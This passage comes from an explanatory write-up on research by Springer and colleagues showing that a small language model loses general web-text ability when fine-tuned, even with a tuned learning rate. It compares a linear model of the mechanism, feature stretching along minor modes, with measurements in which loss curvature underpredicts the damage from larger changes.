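Even when Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate, as developers do in practice, the 30-million-weight model eventually got worse at predicting web text on four of the six fine-tuning tasks in their main comparison (mathematics, Python code, film reviews and RTE). It got worse at the fine-tuning task itself on two of the six, RTE and the question-classification task TREC. A lower learning rate can delay the loss of general ability but often makes the model fit the new task less well, much as λ does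 in the linear model. Springer and colleagues suggested that LP-FT, weight averaging or mixing in old data might help, but did not test them.

Perplexity cannot confirm the proposed mechanism. In the linear model, fine-tuning does damage by stretching the features along minor modes, from a length of √σ to √τ. Testing whether this happens in language models would require measuring the features of the same fine-tuned models along their early-learned and late-learned directions.

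Another measurement suggests that the linear model is incomplete. In that model, the curvature of the loss fully explains why sensitivity to noise grows during pretraining. In the trained language models, curvature predicted the effect of very small changes well, but for larger changes, from either noise or fine-tuning, the loss rose substantially more than predicted.
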